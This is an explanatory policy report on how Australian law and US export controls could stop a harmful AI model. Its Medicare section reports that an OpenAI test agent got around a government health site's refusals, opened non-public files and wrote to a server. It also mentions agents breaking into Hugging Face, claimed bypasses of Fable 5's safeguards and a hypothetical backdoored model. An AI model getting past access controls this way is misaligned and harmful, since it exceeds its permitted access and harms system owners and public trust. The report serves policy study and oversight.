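The Minister can authorise directions to several companies at once. Often the sensible course would be to direct the developer to withdraw the model, and to direct the data centre's operator only if that failed. But the Minister must be satisfied that the requirements are met for each company separately, including that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to respond. If OpenAI was cooperating fully, the Minister couldn't direct it and would have little reason to.

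The government has the clearest legal basis for ordering the affected banks and hospitals to disconnect from the model, since large banks and hospitals with intensive care units are themselves critical infrastructure. If a faulty model was misreading scans in two hospitals, an order to those hospitals might be enough. This method would work poorly for a hundred hospitals, because the Act doesn't let the Minister specify companies by class, and the Minister would need to identify and name each one. The model would also keep running for all its other users. A bank under attack may not be a customer of the model at all, and then it could only disconnect from the internet.

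A telecommunications company could also cut the data centre's connection. The older power in section 30EF lets the Minister stop a telecommunications service that is prejudicial to security, but it can't be used here because the Minister can't aim it at a particular customer. An action direction under Part 3A doesn't have that restriction, but it would still disconnect every other tenant on the same link.

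### Sabotage at a Tasmanian data centre

In Good Ancestors' first scenario, saboteurs disable a data centre's cooling and power in midsummer. Hospital diagnostic tools and bank fraud checks that depend on a model running there stop working. The charity argues that the government could direct the hospitals and banks but not the data centre.

The trigger is probably met. Part 3A has covered physical incidents since the 2024 changes, and an indirect effect on a hospital's reliability is enough. The Minister would also need to find a serious risk to social or economic stability, which would be easier after a day without fraud checks than after an hour. Health and banking regulators can presumably supervise their own sectors, but if none of them can direct a data centre, existing law doesn't provide an effective response.

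The government could direct the company that runs the centre, contrary to Good Ancestors' view, because the centre is a sector asset. Restoring a damaged sector asset is one of the Act's examples of responding to an incident. The Minister could order the company to install temporary cooling, or to restore service to hospitals before other customers. When deciding whether the order was proportionate, the Minister would have to consider the customers who would wait longer. The company would have protection if those customers sued for damages.

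None of this would help much. The company already wants its data centre working again, so it would probably be taking every reasonable step, and an order can't repair a wrecked cooling plant. Directing the developer might help more. If the developer had spare capacity elsewhere but was giving it to larger customers, the Minister could direct it to serve Australian hospitals first, provided the Act covers developers.

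The government might even be able to ask the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to intervene. Intervention requests are only for cyber security incidents, but unauthorised interference with a computer can count as one even if nobody hacked it, and cutting the power to a server seems to fit. It isn't clear what ASD, a signals intelligence agency, would do about a physical fault such as a broken chiller.

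Good Ancestors makes a much stronger case about prevention. In its scenario, the company assessed physical risks poorly because the Act didn't require it to have a risk management program. An action direction can't make up for that after the servers have overheated.

### A foreign customer in Sydney

In Good Ancestors' second scenario, a foreign customer trains a model on rented processors in Sydney and uses it to attack Australian banks. The data-centre operator can't readily tell which customer is responsible. The charity argues that the government can't use section 35AQ to make the operator isolate or shut down the attacker's work.

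The sector-asset route is again available if the attacks affect a bank that counts as critical infrastructure. The rules determine which banks are critical enough, and not all are. The Minister would also have to conclude that the attacks put economic stability or national security at serious risk, as automated attacks on several large banks probably would. The police might be able to seize the machines under a warrant, and the operator could argue that this was an existing way to respond. But the Act doesn't define a "regulatory system", so it is unclear whether ordinary criminal law counts as one.

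The harder problem is deciding what to order. Shutting down the attacker's account isn't technically feasible if the operator doesn't know which account it is, and shutting down the whole centre, though feasible, would harm many innocent tenants and might not be proportionate. The Secretary could begin with an information-gathering direction for payment records, customer details and network logs. This has to be a separate direction because the government can't use an action direction to demand information for itself. Once the records narrowed the search to a few accounts or one hall, an action direction to suspend them would be much easier to justify.

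If the operator still couldn't find the attacker, ASD could intervene. Unauthorised access to a bank's computers is clearly a cyber security incident, and the government can request an intervention at a sector asset too. ASD staff could examine the servers, find the model and disconnect the machines running it. The Act rules out "offensive cyber action" but doesn't define it. Disconnecting a rented server in Sydney looks defensive, but deleting the attacker's model from it is more open to argument, even though ASD is allowed to delete programs and data during an intervention.

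Directing the developer would be pointless, since the foreign attacker developed the model. If the attacker were instead using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the company behind the model could close the account. In either case, the attacker may have copied the weights out of the country before anyone acted. Switching off the Sydney machines would stop the attacks from Sydney, but the attacker could rent others elsewhere.

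Good Ancestors also suggests that, if the Act covered the centre, the operator would have to register "interest and control information" about customers who rent computing power. This seems mistaken. Under section 6 and the registration rules, that information concerns entities with a substantial ownership interest in the asset, or an interest that gives them influence over it. A customer who rents processors by the hour would rarely have either, so bringing the data centre under the Act wouldn't by itself produce a list of its customers.

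Good Ancestors' *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) addresses this problem more directly. It recommended applying stricter risk-management rules to critical data storage or processing assets, partly so that operators would have to consider foreign influence through the customers who use their computers. An operator that knew its customers could comply with a narrow direction, and the Minister would have less need to consider shutting the whole building. However, the rules would apply to the Sydney centre only if it met the customer test in section 12F for critical data storage or processing assets.

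### When a model harms people but no infrastructure

Suppose a company runs a popular health chatbot on a general-purpose model hosted in Melbourne. After an update, the model begins recommending unsafe doses of common medicines. Several hundred people across the country fall seriously ill in two days. The company doubts that its chatbot is responsible and refuses to withdraw it. Every bank, hospital and power network is working normally.

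The Minister can't use Part 3A, because the incident doesn't affect a critical infrastructure asset. Part 3A requires this even if the illnesses threaten social stability, and the sector-asset route requires it too. Declaring a national emergency wouldn't help, because a declaration replaces only the condition about serious harm to the country. Without a ministerial authorisation, the Secretary can't even use an information-gathering direction to find out what changed in the update. Section 32 isn't available either, because bad medical advice isn't espionage, sabotage or anything else that would normally count as a security matter.

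The position might change if patients filled a hospital's intensive care unit. The Minister could then argue that the chatbot had indirectly reduced the hospital's availability, and so had affected a critical infrastructure asset. On that untested reading, the injuries would matter legally only because they strained a hospital. Three hundred poisonings might be enough for a direction if they happened in one city, but might not be if they were spread evenly around the country, because no single hospital would be under much strain.

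Widening section 12F wouldn't solve this. If the Melbourne data centre became a critical infrastructure asset, the incident would still have to affect the centre's availability, integrity or reliability, or the confidentiality of its information, but the centre would be running as its owner intended. Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia also want the Act to cover models themselves. That would help in the chatbot case, because a model that has started giving dangerous answers is less reliable than it was.

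It wouldn't help if the model was working properly and criminals were using it to defraud pensioners. The model's availability and reliability would be unaffected, and banks would be processing payments that their customers had authorised. Global Shield Australia recommends requiring the companies behind such models to notify the government when people use them to cause serious harm. The government would then learn about the fraud sooner, but would still have no power under Part 3A to stop it. To give it that power, Parliament would have to change the trigger in section 35AB so that serious harm to people was enough, whether or not it affected a critical infrastructure asset.

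## The Medicare portal incident and Australia's proposed changes to the law

Good Ancestors invented its two scenarios, but in 2026 Australia had a real case. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a government health website, and no one in government found out for almost three months. The incident did little damage, but it gives a good idea of what an Australian minister could do about a foreign company's model, and it led the government to promise new AI laws.

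### From the intrusion to the Prime Minister's announcement

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and the site refused some of its requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent then got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

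OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It was doing the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI didn't tell anyone in Australia for another 30 days. On 10 September, it emailed a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, keeps for reports of security flaws. Services Australia looked into the message and informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) on 15 September.

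Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. He also criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would examine why the government's systems had missed the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

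A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the 30 days when OpenAI knew about the incident and the government didn't. Better procedures might have saved most of the five days that Services Australia took. Neither would have helped during the first 54 days, when nobody knew. To detect the incident sooner, OpenAI would have had to watch its test as it ran, or Services Australia would have had to notice a visitor writing files to its server.

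### How many systems the agent entered

News reports disagree about the number of government systems affected, partly because they count different things. Besides the Medicare website, Albanese named three that OpenAI's models may have contacted: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health, and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Information Age reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, later said those three interactions looked "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The models therefore probably contacted four systems in June and broke into one. The count of three websites in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, is less reliable because the article doesn't name them.

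There seems to have been a second incident in New South Wales. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to Infobae. This can't be the June contact, because OpenAI didn't discover that until August. The state's premier, Chris Minns, has said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the crime statistics bureau, but it isn't clear which of the two events he meant.

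### What an emergency direction could have done

Even if the responsible minister had learned of the intrusion on the day it happened, Part 3A of the SOCI Act, which contains Australia's main emergency directions, probably wouldn't have applied. Part 3A requires an effect on a critical infrastructure asset, and a government statistics website doesn't clearly belong to any of the Act's 22 categories. It normally also requires a serious risk to the country's stability, defence or security, but Albanese later described the direct consequences as minor. Without a ministerial authorisation, the government couldn't even have used an information-gathering direction to demand OpenAI's records of the test. ASD could examine the Australian side of the intrusion, but investigators had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to tell them about events inside the company.

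The government's power to direct OpenAI would also have been doubtful. OpenAI didn't own, operate or manage the Medicare website, so the government could have directed it only as the company responsible for its own model or machines. The Act applies to foreign companies, but the sectors it lists are parts of the Australian economy. The test apparently ran overseas, and a computer abroad that is testing an agent for OpenAI's own purposes is hard to place in any of those sectors. The argument for a direction would be stronger if OpenAI were selling the same model to Australian hospitals.

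An order to stop the test would have been simple, but OpenAI didn't know in June that there was anything to stop, and the intrusion was long over by the time it found out. The Australian government didn't need an emergency power, because it owned the website and could switch it off. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, has since asked for the data to go to a newer and better-protected government site. Nobody issued an emergency direction, so the safeguards on such directions weren't tested.

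Suppose the agent had instead entered a large hospital's network and disabled its patient records while looking for the same figures. Hospitals with intensive care units are critical infrastructure assets, so the incident would meet the trigger if the damage was serious enough nationally. The Minister could order the hospital to disconnect if it was unwilling or unable to protect itself. ASD could clean the hospital's computers, and a telecommunications company might be able to block the agent's traffic. These measures would protect one hospital, but the agent could move to another. Ending the test would still require OpenAI's cooperation, or an order that the company felt bound to obey.

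Australia's leverage over a foreign developer depends mostly on what the company has, or wants, in Australia. If OpenAI defied an action direction, a court could fine it roughly A$200,000 at the 2024 rate, which would hardly matter to a company of its size. Losing government contracts, or support for the campus it plans with NEXTDC in Sydney, might matter more, but these are ordinary bargaining tools, not powers under the SOCI Act. In the Medicare case, Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In an emergency, a call like that might well be faster than any direction, if Altman agreed and his staff knew which test to stop.

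### The rapid review

In September the government set up a task force to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with ASD, Services Australia, the Australian AI Safety Institute and other agencies. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not release the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

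Two of the recommendations deal with reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) explains. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Recommendation 4 is that it explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses.

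AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to Parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. An electricity distributor must report a serious cyberattack within 12 hours, but a company whose model carried out the attack has no equivalent deadline.

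Recommendation 8 is that officials consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

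It is unclear whether the June intrusion broke any existing law, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* notes. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police have said that nobody formally reported a crime and that they haven't opened an investigation. The police haven't found that OpenAI acted lawfully, though some news reports take their statement to mean that it did.

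Other recommendations concern the government's own agencies. HeadTopics lists clearer rules on when agencies must report and escalate incidents, better response procedures, and a push to shut down or isolate systems that don't need an internet connection. These changes might have done more good in June than a new criminal offence. The Medicare website was an old system, and the agent couldn't have broken into it if the government had already retired it.

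### The planned regulator and Parliament's proposals

The government also announced a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach mandatory security and safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to report incidents quickly. Companies' duties would include managing serious risks from their models and keeping security controls in place throughout development and use.

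Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because, as Bot Mutiny quotes him, "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". His objection to relying on fines is especially strong in an emergency, when a company might keep a profitable model running and accept a fine months later.

The new standards would apply to every company that develops the most advanced ("frontier") AI models and wants to operate in Australia. That wording might allow the regulator to shut a company out of the Australian market, but the government hasn't announced such a power. A ban would end the company's sales to Australian customers but wouldn't stop it from running tests in another country, so it wouldn't have prevented the June intrusion, which came from a test.

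In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. The committee's final report had appeared by 24 November, when Dynamic Business covered it in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

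The final report has 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the embedded experts would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Companies that train models offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Embedding experts is probably the most promising response to the 54 days in which nobody knew about the intrusion, since an expert with access to OpenAI's test records might have found it much sooner. But the expert would have to look at the right records, and OpenAI's own staff, who had all of them, didn't find the intrusion until August.

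The committee also wants to stop regulators from using the contents of companies' mandatory reports to impose penalties, while still letting them investigate independently. This is in tension with a failure-to-prevent offence. A company that expects prosecution has a reason to report as little as possible, but full protection would give it less reason to prevent the incident. Allowing independent investigation is a sensible compromise, but investigators who can't inspect an overseas company's records may find little evidence beyond what it reported.

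Another recommendation would introduce licences for AI infrastructure such as large data centres. A licence could require an operator to be able to isolate one customer's model on request, but the standards the committee describes concern power, water and location. The government is also encouraging companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence", as Information Age reported. An Australian official can visit a data centre in Sydney, so local training could make an emergency direction easier to enforce, though only against machines in Australia.

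### The five proposed changes to the SOCI Act

The Department of Home Affairs had started a separate reform of the SOCI Act before the Medicare incident. Jill Slay, a cyber security professor, had independently reviewed the Act in a final report of March 2026. On 25 March the Department opened a consultation on only the directions powers in Part 3 of the Act, and said it would consider the review's recommendations separately. Gilbert + Tobin (2026) summarised the consultation for its clients, and it closed on 1 May.

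The first of the five proposed measures would make the older power in section 32 easier to use. The Minister would no longer need an adverse security assessment, but would have to obtain and consider advice from ASIO, the domestic security service. The Minister would also no longer have to rule out every alternative, only consider whether another regulatory system could deal with the risk more effectively. The Department of Home Affairs argues that ASIO is the best judge of a threat, but that a minister may be better placed to weigh it against the economic and commercial effects of an order.

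The Minister would still have to try negotiating first and find the direction reasonably necessary. In the Department's example, a large data-storage company uses an overseas contractor with links to a foreign state-owned enterprise. Talks stall on tightening the contractor's access, and the Minister orders the company to move the most sensitive functions back to Australia. A similar order could restrict who controls an AI model in an Australian data centre. But section 32 covers only critical infrastructure assets, and section 12F leaves out most data centres that run general-purpose models.

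The second measure would let the Minister impose lasting conditions, such as requiring some directors to hold Australian security clearances, on a company whose ownership or management creates a security risk. The Minister would have to review the conditions within a year, and then at least every two years. This measure is too slow for an emergency, but the conditions could include exercises and response plans that would help in one.

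The fourth measure would delay announcements to investors about a dangerous cyber incident if publicity could make the incident worse. It concerns the duty to inform the share market, so it doesn't conflict with the demand for faster reports to government. The fifth would raise the maximum penalty from A$412,500 to A$3.3 million for a company that disobeys a Part 3 direction.

### The vendor-restriction power

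The third measure matters most for AI. It would let the Minister order companies responsible for critical infrastructure to stop using a particular supplier's product by a set date, isolate it from other systems, or stop buying more of it. The Minister could give the order to a class of companies at once, which Part 3A doesn't allow.

A model with hidden behaviour would be a good candidate for a direction. Suppose ASIO learned that a foreign government had secretly trained a popular model to leak patient records when given a certain phrase. The Minister could tell every critical hospital to stop using the model, including in diagnostic tools that other firms had built on it. The hospitals would first have to find out which of their tools used the model, and some suppliers might not tell them.

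The power would be much less useful if the model were simply faulty. The Minister would have to find a material risk prejudicial to national security, and a model that misreads scans because of a bad update probably doesn't pose one. The Department also hasn't designed the measure for a model that needs to be stopped immediately. Its example involves network routers with an undocumented remote-access function, which a sector phases out gradually, and the Minister would have to consider reasonable transition periods. A hospital could be told to add monitoring or isolate a product in the meantime.

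The power would not have helped with the Medicare website either, because the agent came from outside and Services Australia wasn't using it as a product. Removing OpenAI's software from every hospital and bank in Australia would not have changed the agent's access to the internet.

### Support and objections

In its submission of 30 April, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), Good Ancestors supported the first and third measures but doubted that the Minister would know enough to use the new vendor power. It therefore asked the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, which could be voluntary at first, and to require developers to publish safety information. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare website seven weeks later, and the long silence that followed is strong evidence for this part of the argument.

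The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, accepted that the existing power has practical problems but objected to the breadth of the proposed changes. Its *Submission on Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* mainly objects that a company could challenge a direction only in court, where a judge would decide whether it was lawful and not whether it was a good decision. AIIA wants an independent body to be able to consider whether a less disruptive direction would have worked.

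The AIIA's objections to the vendor power are more specific. The Department hasn't defined a "high-risk" vendor, so a supplier couldn't know in advance what might get its product banned. The supplier might lose all its customers in a sector without a clear right to be heard. The government also doesn't intend to publish directions, so a software firm might face urgent demands from several hospitals to replace the model in its tool, with no independent way to check that a direction existed.

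The AIIA is right about the missing definition, and the problem is worse for AI than for routers. The AIIA wants published criteria and a documented technical basis for every ban. Good Ancestors supports the power but points out that hospitals and governments have no standard set of tests for judging a model. A minister who banned a model might therefore struggle to produce the evidence the AIIA asks for, so the transparency that Good Ancestors wants would also help vendors.

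The AIIA's case for hearings and long transition periods is less convincing when a model is already causing harm. A short temporary order, followed within days by a review of its merits, would give vendors some protection without making the Minister wait. The AIIA also asks that ASIO's advice concern the particular company receiving a direction. That is a reasonable safeguard when the company is the risk, but it makes little sense for a hundred hospitals whose only connection with the threat is that they bought the same product.

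### Whether any of the proposals would stop a model

None of the government's announced proposals would clearly give a minister the power to order a developer to stop a model that is causing widespread harm. The vendor power comes closest, but it would only require certain customers to stop using the model. The regulator would punish companies for breaching their duties, and the failure-to-prevent offence would give developers a reason to build monitoring and shutdown controls. That could prevent some incidents, but it wouldn't help a minister during an incident if the developer wasn't responding.

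None of this is law yet. In September, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, hoped to introduce AI bills before the end of 2026 and pass them early in 2027, according to Infobae. The government now expects to publish details of its AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027. By early December, seven months after the consultation closed, there was no public sign of a bill for the five SOCI measures.

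## The United States export-control order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

### From the order to the model's return

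Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against use in cyberattacks and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations, to help them defend computer systems. The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

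Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspended access about three and a half hours later, according to IsDown's copy of the company's service notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available. Daily talks followed, and on 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

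The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the Fable 5 outage about 19. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds these figures down, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* rounds them up to "roughly three" weeks. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* dates the order to 13 June because it was already Saturday in India. TheNote's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* wrongly puts the end of the controls on 4 July and the outage at 23 days.

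A more misleading error was the report that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with nationality checks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) withdrew that report four days later because it couldn't verify it, but the claim still appears in TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The claim implies that Anthropic found a way to sort its users by nationality within a week, and there is no sign that it did.

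### How an export rule applied to a chatbot

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a public list of controlled technologies, but adding to it can take time. BIS can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. However, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

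Bloomberg obtained Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. Lutnick told the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He warned of criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could apply through an online portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The licence requirement worked as a ban because Anthropic had to refuse access until it had a licence.

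Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California might show a controlled chip design to a Brazilian colleague who is on a work visa. Under the regulations, this counts as an export to Brazil. It would not count as an export if the colleague were a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

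Because of this rule, Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. That would have missed a Brazilian using Fable 5 in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one. Anthropic also would have had to trust every business that built a tool on Fable 5 to check its own users, because Anthropic deals with the business and not the tool's users.

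### From Anthropic to the companies that resell its models

The Commerce Department sent its letter only to Anthropic. Anthropic then asked Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers Claude through its Bedrock service, to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). AWS posted its notice about four hours after the letter arrived, based on the time in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that by the next morning, requests were failing at Netlify, a web-hosting company that forwards customers' requests to Anthropic.

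Each of these companies offered Fable 5 by name, so none had to work out which of its customers were running it. That would have been much harder for a host that rents out bare machines. The shutdown was also fairly precise, since AWS and GitHub kept offering Anthropic's other models and nobody had to cut power to a data centre.

To direct AWS and GitHub under Part 3A of the SOCI Act, an Australian minister would have to name each company and meet the conditions for each one. The Commerce Department needed only one letter, because Anthropic controlled the model and its resellers cooperated. Anthropic later restored access on its own services first, then worked with the cloud companies to restore it on theirs. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on AWS on 1 July.

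### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law fits a model's weights fairly well, because anyone who receives the weights has the technology itself. But ordinary users of Fable 5 never received the weights. They sent text to a server and got text back, and it is doubtful that Anthropic exported anything by sending that text.

BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would give BIS authority over remote access. Congress would hardly need the bill if BIS already had that authority. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay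 on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs. This is a good answer as long as distillation, like reverse engineering, is slow and difficult.

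Rozenshtein considers whether the model's answers could count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks may be controlled items. Anthropic might then be exporting technology whenever the model gave a foreign user instructions for such a tool. That would be a reason to block those answers, but not to stop a student in Toronto from using the model to edit an essay. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers.

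The military-intelligence provision has a similar problem, because it covers particular countries while the order applied to people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. American sanctions law already reaches some cloud services, but the Harvard essay considers it an even weaker basis for the order, partly because that law protects "informational materials" from control.

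The order's legal basis was therefore weakest for ordinary remote users, who were most of the people it cut off. No court appears to have ruled on it. A customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Despite the legal doubts, Anthropic complied on the night of 12 June because it risked criminal penalties if it disobeyed, but it publicly disagreed with the order.

### The argument over how dangerous the model was

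David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the weakness in Fable 5, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

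Members of Congress later questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, about Amazon's role. According to S&P Global, he replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Cyber Security News reported that over 80 security specialists, including senior people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to end the restrictions. They had a practical reason to object, since security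 teams were using these models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

Anthropic had a financial interest in the dispute, since it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it ran the comparisons with other models itself. The claim that CAISI's researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic. The government hasn't published the evaluation that Kessler described, so outsiders can't check whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

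The government's case is harder to accept because, according to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated the export controls. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but Anthropic's critics in government had a motive unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards.

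Anthropic had a specific problem to fix, and during the suspension it trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

### What the outage cost businesses

The clearest account of the damage comes from Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued. The San Jose company makes software that drafts court documents for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its product. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, though a company seeking an urgent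 court order has a strong incentive to describe its losses this way. Its more persuasive argument was that AI products improve so quickly that a company can't catch up after a suspension.

Other customers, including businesses with only American staff, mostly had to find out where they were using the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales system and customer service that sent requests to Fable 5, and to disable or reroute each one. Some tools used the model under another name or switched to the newest Claude model automatically.

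Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the order's total cost. It was probably modest compared with what a similar order could cost later, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A hospital that had spent a year testing a diagnostic tool on one model couldn't safely switch to another overnight.

Because there was no end date, customers had to decide whether to rebuild their products on another model or wait for Fable 5 without knowing if the wait would last days or months. A week into the outage, Info-Tech Research Group, which advises companies on technology, told its readers that buyers now had to consider who could cut off their access to a model.

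### Export control as an emergency power

The legal threshold was much easier to meet than Australia's. The Commerce Department only had to find a risk to national security, so it could act before an attack happened. It didn't have to show that the model had harmed anyone or affected a bank or hospital. However, the risk had to involve technology reaching foreigners. Export law would be very poorly suited to stopping an American health chatbot that was recommending unsafe doses of medicine to American patients.

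Anthropic was about as easy to compel as any developer could be. It is an American company with offices, staff and a large business to protect in the United States, and it complied within hours with an order it thought was wrong. An Australian minister would not have that leverage over it. The Commerce Department would also struggle against a hostile host that ran its own copy of a model and ignored the order. Export law can forbid someone to send model weights abroad, but the department can't use it to retrieve a copy that has already been sent.

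A licence requirement is a blunt way to make a model safer. It let the Commerce Department withhold permission, but the fixes came through negotiation. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which 9to5Mac quotes, lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing. President Trump had signed an executive order making this sort of cooperation voluntary ten days before the first letter, but it is hard to call Anthropic's promises voluntary when the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

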